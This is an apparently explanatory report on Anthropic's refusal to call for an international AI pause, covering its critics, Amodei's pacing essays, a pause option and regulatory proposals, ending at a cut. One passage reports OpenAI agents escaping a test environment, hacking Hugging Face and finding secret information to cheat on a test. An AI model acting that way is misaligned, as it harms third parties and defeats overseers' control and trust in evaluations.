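# Anthropic's refusal to call for an AI pause, and the case for saying it should

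## The dispute and its main events

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence, best known for its chatbot Claude. Its leaders warn publicly that AI could slip out of human control, and they build some of the most capable AI in the world. Some researchers and campaigners argue that a company with those beliefs should publicly call for an international agreement to stop developing such AI, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. Anthropic's position has changed considerably since 2025, and it now wants the whole industry to slow down, but it still has not called for such an agreement. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

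### The company and its critics

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a developer that put safety first. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of stock market trading, on 19 November 2026, after the largest public share offering on record. Its shareholders now expect profits from a technology that its senior leaders describe as a threat to human existence.

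Amodei uses a theory he calls the race to the top to explain why people worried about AI would build it. In this theory, a careful company at the front leads its rivals to adopt better safety practices, because they copy its published methods and compete with it for staff and customers who care about safety. Amodei writes that this influence is stronger when the careful company is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Both sides therefore care a great deal about a developer's lead, meaning how many months it is ahead of its nearest rival.

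The critics ("halt advocates" in this report) want an international halt, which would be a verified agreement among states, including the US and China, to stop development towards superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the longest history among them. By its account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Two decades later, it judged that the field was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. MIRI now asks for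 an "urgent, international pause on frontier AI development". Frontier AI refers to the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building the next ones.

PauseAI is younger and works through protest. PauseAI Global (2026) describes itself as an international citizens' movement for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place. It wants the pause to be based on a treaty. ControlAI, a campaign group, is trying to build a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and abroad. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the international governance of AI, wrote the open letter that first brought the idea of a pause into public debate.

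ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, whereas MIRI and PauseAI want to pause work on the most capable general systems. Neither MIRI nor PauseAI wants a permanent pause, and MIRI writes that it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

The dispute has become urgent in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI. In a passage quoted in the forecaster Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei describes a range from mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. The industry is somewhere in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing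 more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, though it remained much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue. It added that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

### Four acts that the word "pause" covers

People on both sides use "pause" to mean several different actions that a company in Anthropic's position could take, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them.

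The most drastic option is for one company to stop developing more capable models on its own. It could stop whatever its rivals do (a unilateral pause), or stop first and resume if they do not follow within a set time (a conditional pause). Anthropic has done neither. Favaro and Clark granted that a single company could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause and would mainly change who was in front. In its proposal, PauseAI (2024) accepted that companies and countries will not give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on, and concluded that the pause has to be global.

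A company can also publicly call on governments to impose an international halt on every developer, including itself, and keep building until the halt takes effect. This is the main demand that halt advocates make of Anthropic, which has made no such call. Around 500 people marched through London to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause, in what PauseAI describes as the largest protest ever to focus on AI safety.

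Supporting a pause option is a weaker step than calling for a pause. A company that supports the option backs the agreements and verification tools that would make a coordinated pause possible, without asking anyone to pause now. Anthropic has supported the option since June 2026. Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have it, and promised research towards it. They also said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

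Advocates of a halt had a similar idea earlier. In explaining its 2023 strategy, MIRI proposed that if the political will for a moratorium was missing, the next best aim was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if policymakers later decided to. This fallback is about as far as Anthropic has gone in supporting a coordinated stop.

Pacing is Amodei's term for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training". One way to pace is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later models. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started to pace itself on a smaller scale. Lifland lists a 14-day waiting period, which the company is adopting as an experiment, and a six-week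 delay to one run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. Other research continues in the meantime.

On the day of the share offering, Amodei compared AI developers to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and might choose 90. By that comparison, a company that paced itself would still move faster than it did before. ABC News reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has staff embedded at Anthropic, had recently found the company developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

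### From the open letter to the second pacing essay

FLI published its open letter in March 2023. According to Dawn (2026), the letter called for a six-month halt to give safety measures time to catch up, and its backers included Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI. The letter appealed to governments as well as companies (Singapore Law Watch, *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*), but no halt followed.

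MIRI nevertheless took some encouragement from that year. ChatGPT had appeared, senior AI scientists were speaking openly about extinction, and politicians were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. Anthropic's chief executive signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. During 2023 MIRI began to prioritise policy and public communication over research, and its top objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

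Despite his concern about the risk, Amodei said in an August 2025 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison that he was not at all in favour of pausing the technology and thought it "just not possible". Late that year tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

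On 26 January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of some 20,000 words on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found its remedies more valuable than its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an advance copy in which Amodei called what was coming a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", a view that makes him unlikely to campaign for a halt.

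*When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, was the first sign of movement from Anthropic. In it, Favaro and Clark asked for the option of a pause, but many readers took this as a call for one. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. The following week, the campaign group ControlAI published a correction, *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which was right about the wording. ControlAI also pointed to a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, and Clark replied, "We're going to keep building it." In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) still described the June report as a call to slow or suspend development.

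In July OpenAI disclosed an accident in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had left their confined test environment and reached the internet. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. OpenAI, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information it could use to cheat on the test. Some commentators called the agents rogue. Researchers replied that this made them sound too human, since they were working on a goal people had set. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei later gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, along with the speed of recursive self-improvement.

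Around the same time, some 1,337 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, and Clark noted that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is closer to supporting the option of a pause than to calling for a halt.

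On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years pretraining models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was quitting the industry and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Fortune reported his resignation the next morning in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), a headline that quotes his statement. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he had left to hold AI companies accountable.

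Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He now wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. But he argued that the pause the signatories wanted in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Part 2 followed on 30 November, eleven days after the share offering. Amodei proposed legislation that would include waiting periods, and described the first steps Anthropic had taken on its own. He repeated that he did not want AI development to stop or pause, but added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it was possible to build AI safely.

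## Why Anthropic rejects a pause

In November, Amodei ruled out stopping or pausing AI development. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. His other reasons, given elsewhere, are that even mild restraint faces opposition backed by an enormous amount of money, and that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful.

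Anthropic's case against a pause, at its strongest, goes roughly like this. Many companies and countries could build powerful AI, and the method is simple enough that if one gives up, another will get there almost as soon. A pause that binds only those who agree to it would hand the technology to those who refuse, and authoritarian states are the most likely to refuse. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that AI could have helped cure. These harms might be worth accepting if AI were certain to end in disaster, but Amodei rejects the view that the odds are fixed, which he compares to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful developers will also have AI that helps defend against AI that others build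 carelessly. On this argument, someone worried about the technology should help build it well and bring the rest of the industry along.

The premises about rival states and money support the claim that a pause is infeasible, while those about benefits and safety support the claim that it is undesirable. The theory that a careful company improves other companies supports the narrower claim that Anthropic itself should not drop out.

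### Rival states and hostile money

Amodei made the argument about rival states most fully in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that humanity probably made powerful AI inevitable by inventing the transistor. If one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he did not see "how we could possibly convince them to stop", given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt.

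The claim about companies is hard to dispute, since Anthropic has rivals of about its own strength. The claim about states is a forecast of how governments would respond to an offer that also bound the United States, and Amodei infers it from their incentives. But in the same essay, he criticizes people who are sure that AI will seek power for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He may be right about governments, but he accepts the forecast on less evidence than he demands from pessimists about AI.

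In Collison's interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that he had proposed only slight restraints and now had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports, for example, that Huang's chip company, Nvidia, answered Amodei's calls for regulation that same summer by accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. By January, Amodei added that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls on chips and modest rules for AI.

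These defeats are the best evidence he has that a halt can't be achieved, since a government that rejects small restrictions will probably reject a very large one. They are also awkward for him, because since the share offering, Anthropic's own $1.75 trillion has been part of the capital that stands to lose from a halt.

Both premises are predictions about what other people will do. If they are true, a campaign for an international halt will probably fail, but a halt could still be good and Anthropic could still be right to ask for one. A government can expect its rivals to keep their nuclear weapons and still propose that everyone disarm. Advocates also want the halt to be a verified agreement that includes China. There would be no such halt if China kept building, so the objection that it would do so is an objection to a one-sided pause.

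Amodei thinks a pause will not happen, but to conclude that Anthropic should not ask for one, he also needs the premise that asking does harm. He argued this in January, writing that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI had become the most prominent, and had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He thought a backlash was inevitable and had left the issue polarised and gridlocked. He concluded that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible", and that the most constructive course was to advocate limited rules while learning whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

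Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed Anthropic closely and critically, tells the history differently. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on people who concluded that the warnings were overblown because no catastrophe has happened so far. He does think the 2023 open letter was a mistake. But if economic interests caused most of the backlash, milder language would not have prevented it, and Amodei's reason for keeping quiet is much weaker.

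The backlash argument also depended on the evidence available in January. Amodei thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September, after the Hugging Face incident, he was warning of such a danger. He wrote that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He then asked for stronger action, though for pacing rather than a pause.

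### Cures, and whether anyone can build AI safely

The argument from benefits would apply even to a halt that every country obeyed. It is personal for Amodei, because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate, Lichtenberg reports, rose from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent within three or four years. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that a great many people would therefore die for each year of delay.

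He does not think this settles the matter. Collison put to him an extreme version of the argument, that if AI could bring 10 per cent annual economic growth, the biggest risk was surely slowing it down. Amodei replied that some of the dangers could "threaten humanity or civilization", and that he would accept 9 per cent growth instead of 10 to insure against them.

That premium is larger than it sounds. After ten years at 9 per cent growth, an economy is about as big as it would have been after nine years at 10 per cent. Over a decade, then, the insurance Amodei was willing to buy in 2025 would reduce growth about as much as a single year of no growth. A one-year halt to frontier development would probably reduce it less, because people would go on using the AI they already had. The same reasoning does not extend to a twenty-year halt. Slowing down also delays cures, so now that Amodei wants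 to slow down, his argument from benefits can only be about how much delay is too much.

Anthropic's case against a pause depends most on the premise that superintelligence can be built safely. If it can't, the benefits will never arrive and it hardly matters which country builds it first. Amodei has said for some time that it can be built safely. At Davos, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he described the danger as one that "if we all work together we can address", and said that people could learn through science to control these systems. In a July 2025 interview quoted by Lichtenberg, he called the argument that AI cannot be built safely "nonsense", and those who make it "intellectually and morally unserious".

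Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this premise without really arguing for it. He calls it a belief in operational excellence, meaning that if everyone does their job well and with moderate caution, the risk falls to an acceptable level. He grants that this is mostly true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most of the problems in practice apart from the economic and social effects, but he doubts that it will hold for much more capable ones. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the January essay, objects that Amodei has reversed the burden of proof. Stewart argues that Amodei wants critics to prove that a developer's project will destroy the world, when the developer ought to show that it will not.

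Anthropic once accepted something close to Stewart's standard. A reader who reposted the Collison interview compared it with the company's "Core Views on AI Safety" of March 2023. There, Anthropic said it should always act as though safety might prove extremely hard, unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It also warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how more powerful models will behave.

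Many halt advocates accept that it is possible to build AI safely. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, and thinks a pause is how to make that safe. That premise counts against a pause only if it means that developers can build AI safely on roughly the present schedule or one only somewhat slower. Amodei believes this too, but it is a much bolder claim, and his reasons for thinking that care reduces risk do not show how much time the care will take.

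### The race to the top

Amodei says the race to the top is meant to change what other AI companies do, not to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous kind. The careful company is supposed to influence the others by publishing its methods and competing with them for staff and customers. He adds that its detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible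 hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody is directing it.

Some results are visible. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties a developer's safety measures to how dangerous its models have become, and it hoped others would follow. It also developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and Amodei says other companies have since adopted aspects of it. The evidence for the recruitment effect, however, is his own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite X whether or not it mattered to them, so the rival may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

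Amodei admits that a company in the lead also speeds up everyone else. He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this for six years and has surely made many mistakes. He also says that it has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

Mowshowitz's main reply is that the strategy starts two races. Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top on safety, and its rivals respond by speeding up in both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safety the race to the top produces, and he thinks that what Anthropic offers on safety is "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company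 that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

The good practices that rivals copied from Anthropic have to be weighed against the time everyone lost because the field moved faster, and that time may be what alignment research needed most. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says his company's record validates the strategy, but that record can't show what would have happened without Anthropic.

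Even if the theory is entirely right, it is only an argument against leaving the race unilaterally. An international halt would stop Anthropic's rivals too, so Anthropic would not need to be ahead of them to influence them. The theory also gives Anthropic no reason to keep quiet while it builds. A public call for a halt could be what a recruit mentions to OpenAI.

### What to do with the extra time

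Amodei objects to the pause that people wanted in 2023 because he thinks researchers could have done little with it, not because of China or money. He wrote in September that the question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or hacking, so researchers who wanted to know why an AI deceives people, or how to stop it, had nothing suitable to study. Amodei compares it to investigating human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

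He says the picture is now totally different, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers do not. He believes a slowdown that gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time for alignment.

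According to Anthropic's June report, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

The models can also do some of the research themselves. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using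 about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, safety researchers can get more done in a month in 2026 than they could in 2023.

The bacteria comparison is a good argument about laboratory work, but people could have used the time for other things too. Amodei says pacing would give society more time for public deliberation about AI, which he calls a good thing. People could have begun deliberating in 2023, however weak the models were. Diplomats and engineers could also have started on the agreements and verification tools that Anthropic now says the world should have.

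This argument about timing no longer counts against a pause, but Amodei could revive it in another form. If the models of 2028 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, a long halt would again leave researchers studying the wrong models, and it would be better to keep training new models slowly and study each in turn. That would be a good reason to prefer pacing to a pause, but such rapid change would also reduce the value of the year or two he hopes to gain.

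### From "just not possible" to "undesirable"

Amodei's public statements over sixteen months show how far he has moved, and on what.

| Date and source | On stopping or pausing | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Collison interview | "just not possible" | Not at all, or "only slow it down a little bit" |
| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "fundamentally untenable" | Substantial slowing is also untenable, but a "slight moderation" is possible if democracies deny chips to autocracies |
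| September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Made little sense in 2023; pacing does not mean halting | "We must slow the pace" |
| November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | "both infeasible and undesirable" | Developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" |

Amodei's view on stopping AI development has hardly changed, but in eight months he went from calling a slowdown untenable to calling it necessary. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quoted him in September describing the speed of progress as a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

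Pacing greatly extends an idea he already held in January, that if democracies kept chips from their rivals, they could use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He thought then that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. The extra year or two he hoped for in September could double the time remaining on that estimate, and it is hard to see how that differs from the substantial slowing he had called untenable.

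Between January and September, the biggest change was in his estimate of the danger and of what researchers could do with more time. Authoritarian states were still interested in AI, and investors still wanted profits. Some of the politics had also changed by November, when he could point to a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his across the industry, and to a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Judgements about what is feasible can evidently go out of date within a year, which is a reason to treat "infeasible" as a forecast and keep checking it.

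The reasons he gives have also shifted. In 2025 he said adversaries would not stop. In November he said "we" must not let them get there first. That is a reason not to pause while they continue, but it leaves open whether they might agree to pause too. The other two reasons in his November sentence, benefits and safety, are reasons not to want any halt. Although "infeasible" comes first in the phrase, most of the reasons that follow support "undesirable".

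### Where Jack Clark differs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of public benefit, talks about a pause differently. The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he argued that society can slow AI down, and compared the present to the twentieth-century oil boom, which eventually required sensible policies to keep the public's confidence. Two weeks later, in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he told the journalist Faisal Islam that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that Anthropic wanted to build a brake.

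Clark went on to imagine the world using it. People might decide to take all the benefits they could for biology and medicine, he said, and "take a pause on AI research" while they absorbed the changes to society. This answers one of Amodei's main objections, that a pause would take away cures. Clark suggests that people could stop building more powerful models and still use the existing ones to look for cures. Some cures may need more powerful models, though, and a pause would delay those.

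Clark also treats feasibility as something to work on. In a sentence quoted by Scientific American, he and Favaro say the option is meant to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up with the technology. In September, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported his description of the difficulty. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all of them acted, but each loses by acting alone. Countries that overfish a shared sea are in this position, and the usual remedy is an agreement that binds them all. If slowing AI is a problem of that kind, then a joint slowdown is desirable but hard to arrange.

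Neither Clark nor Amodei has asked for a pause now, and both intend to keep building in the meantime. But Clark can imagine circumstances in which the world would be right to stop for a while even though AI was going well enough to be useful. The only circumstance Amodei mentions in his November essay is one in which Anthropic no longer believes AI can be built safely.

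## What Anthropic asks for instead

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for the means to pause AI development. It has since asked for a government power to block dangerous models and a legal limit on how quickly companies may use AI to improve AI. The proposals have become more specific over time. The first described an agreement among several countries, and the latest outlines a US law.

### The option of a pause

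Most of *When AI builds itself* is about how much of Anthropic's work Claude now does. In a few paragraphs near the end, Favaro and Clark ask for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" and explain what would make a pause credible.

Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark expected this to be harder than other kinds of arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Favaro and Clark raised these three questions without proposing answers.

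They did not think the task was impossible. Their precedent was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But they noted that the equipment and trust behind such agreements had taken decades to build, and that "we don't have that long."

Besides research, Anthropic promised to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies over the following months, and to publish what came of it.

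The pause that Favaro and Clark describe closely resembles the international halt that advocates want, since both depend on a verified agreement between countries. Favaro and Clark's pause would be temporary, and might only be a slowdown. The larger difference is that they did not ask governments to start negotiating it.

### Was it a call for a pause?

Some journalists reported the proposal accurately. The headline of the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) said the pause was for use "if risks grow", and Scientific American wrote that companies "should be ready to slow down". Others went further, such as SiliconANGLE (2026), which reported that Anthropic was calling on the top laboratories to consider "slamming on the brakes".

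Their mistake had some basis in the text. Just before they asked for the option, Favaro and Clark wrote that if it were possible to slow the technology effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing", which goes further than wanting the option. In the next sentence, though, they warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. They liked the idea of an effective slowdown but doubted that anyone could arrange one yet, and they didn't ask anyone to begin one.

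ControlAI was therefore right that Anthropic had not called for a pause. It also argued that the company had been vague on purpose. According to ControlAI, Anthropic and OpenAI both talk about risks and benefits without committing to anything specific. They show concern to worried employees, journalists and politicians, and enthusiasm to investors and other politicians, so that each audience believes the company shares its priorities. ControlAI compared this with how the oil industry defended leaded petrol and the tobacco industry defended cigarettes. It advised readers to disregard hedged statements and look at what the companies do and what they state plainly. It thought Anthropic had stated only one thing plainly, which was that it was pursuing recursive self-improvement. It predicted that Amodei might now speak out less against a pause, and that the companies would change little in practice.

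That reading of Anthropic's intentions is partly fair, since Favaro and Clark subtitled their piece "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement". But they also wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, and their evidence suggested a future in which AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results.

Several readers defended Anthropic. Some complained that ControlAI had judged a long article by two sentences and ignored its discussion of competition, which in their view fully explained why the company made no hard commitments. Others noted that ControlAI had cut short Clark's answer on CNN. After saying that Anthropic would keep building, he used his image of a car without a brake pedal and suggested that people might one day want to slow down and use the advances they already had. Another objection was that ControlAI had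 mistaken a disagreement for a deception, because someone who expects AI to go well with sensible precautions will want the option to pause as one of them, yet still think that pausing today would be a very serious mistake.

Someone could hold that last view honestly, and it fits what Amodei has written since. The argument from competition is weaker. Competition gives a company a good reason not to promise that it will stop alone, but no such reason to hedge a promise to stop if everyone else near the frontier verifiably stops, because keeping that promise wouldn't put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Yet Favaro and Clark wrote only that "we expect that we would" stop in that case. ControlAI had found a real gap, though it had less evidence for the motive.

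### A power to block dangerous models

Amodei wrote about a different kind of brake that same month. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, including ones in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen several times with its own voluntary rules.

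He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to Favaro and Clark, had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring the other three dangers sooner. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. To prevent political favouritism, Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and protect companies against arbitrary decisions.

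This is a power to stop one model at a time. A company can still train its next model, and it never has to wait if its models pass. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He left those measures for later because "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He did not discuss a pause, and he mentioned Favaro and Clark's article only in a footnote.

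His foreign policy also differed from theirs in emphasis. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries would eventually accept its standards. Such a coalition might one day give China a reason to negotiate. In the short run it is a plan for staying ahead of China, whereas the pause option requires a way for Chinese developers and their foreign competitors to check on each other.

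### The July petition

On 28 July, the employees' petition took up the idea of a pause option. It made a single request, for the tools to pace development (Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On the first evening, one observer counted 546 signatures on the petition from Anthropic staff, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was nearly one in ten people at Anthropic, one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the petition as companies, and Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need.

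Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That was not true of all of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

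People with such different views could sign the same text because its drafters had worded it carefully. Mowshowitz, who called it the most important open letter in years, especially admired how they separated preparing to act from acting, and how they wrote of pacing where earlier campaigners had written of a pause or a shutdown. He wanted them to be more explicit about the danger, but thought they had gone about as far as they could without losing important signatories.

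Nate Soares of MIRI called the petition "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it still played down the danger. Its opening sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement about how much it might improve people's commutes.

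Mowshowitz and Soares can both be right. The mild wording helped persuade chief scientists and company founders to sign, which gave the request weight in Washington. It also didn't commit signatories to wanting a slowdown or a halt, so Amodei could sign in July and reject a pause in November without contradicting himself.

### Three steps in September

Amodei took the title of his September essay from the petition, and set out three steps for slowing the industry down.

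The first request is for every frontier company to let outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government help. One difficulty is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, had raised this problem when he signed the July petition.

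The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wants them to keep their export controls on chips while they do so.

Only the first step binds Anthropic. Amodei committed the company to it immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to make them do the same. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The other two steps depend on what other companies and governments do, and Amodei did not say what Anthropic would do if they refused.

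The step Anthropic took is also the one that does not slow anything down by itself. An embedded evaluator can tell the public that a company is moving dangerously fast but cannot make it stop. Evaluators can, however, help companies keep a agreement to slow down, because each company has more reason to keep its word when an outside evaluator working inside the other would notice cheating. Favaro and Clark said in June that a pause needed this kind of assurance, so the first step is a small, working part of the pause option, although so far it covers companies and not countries.

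### Five principles for a law

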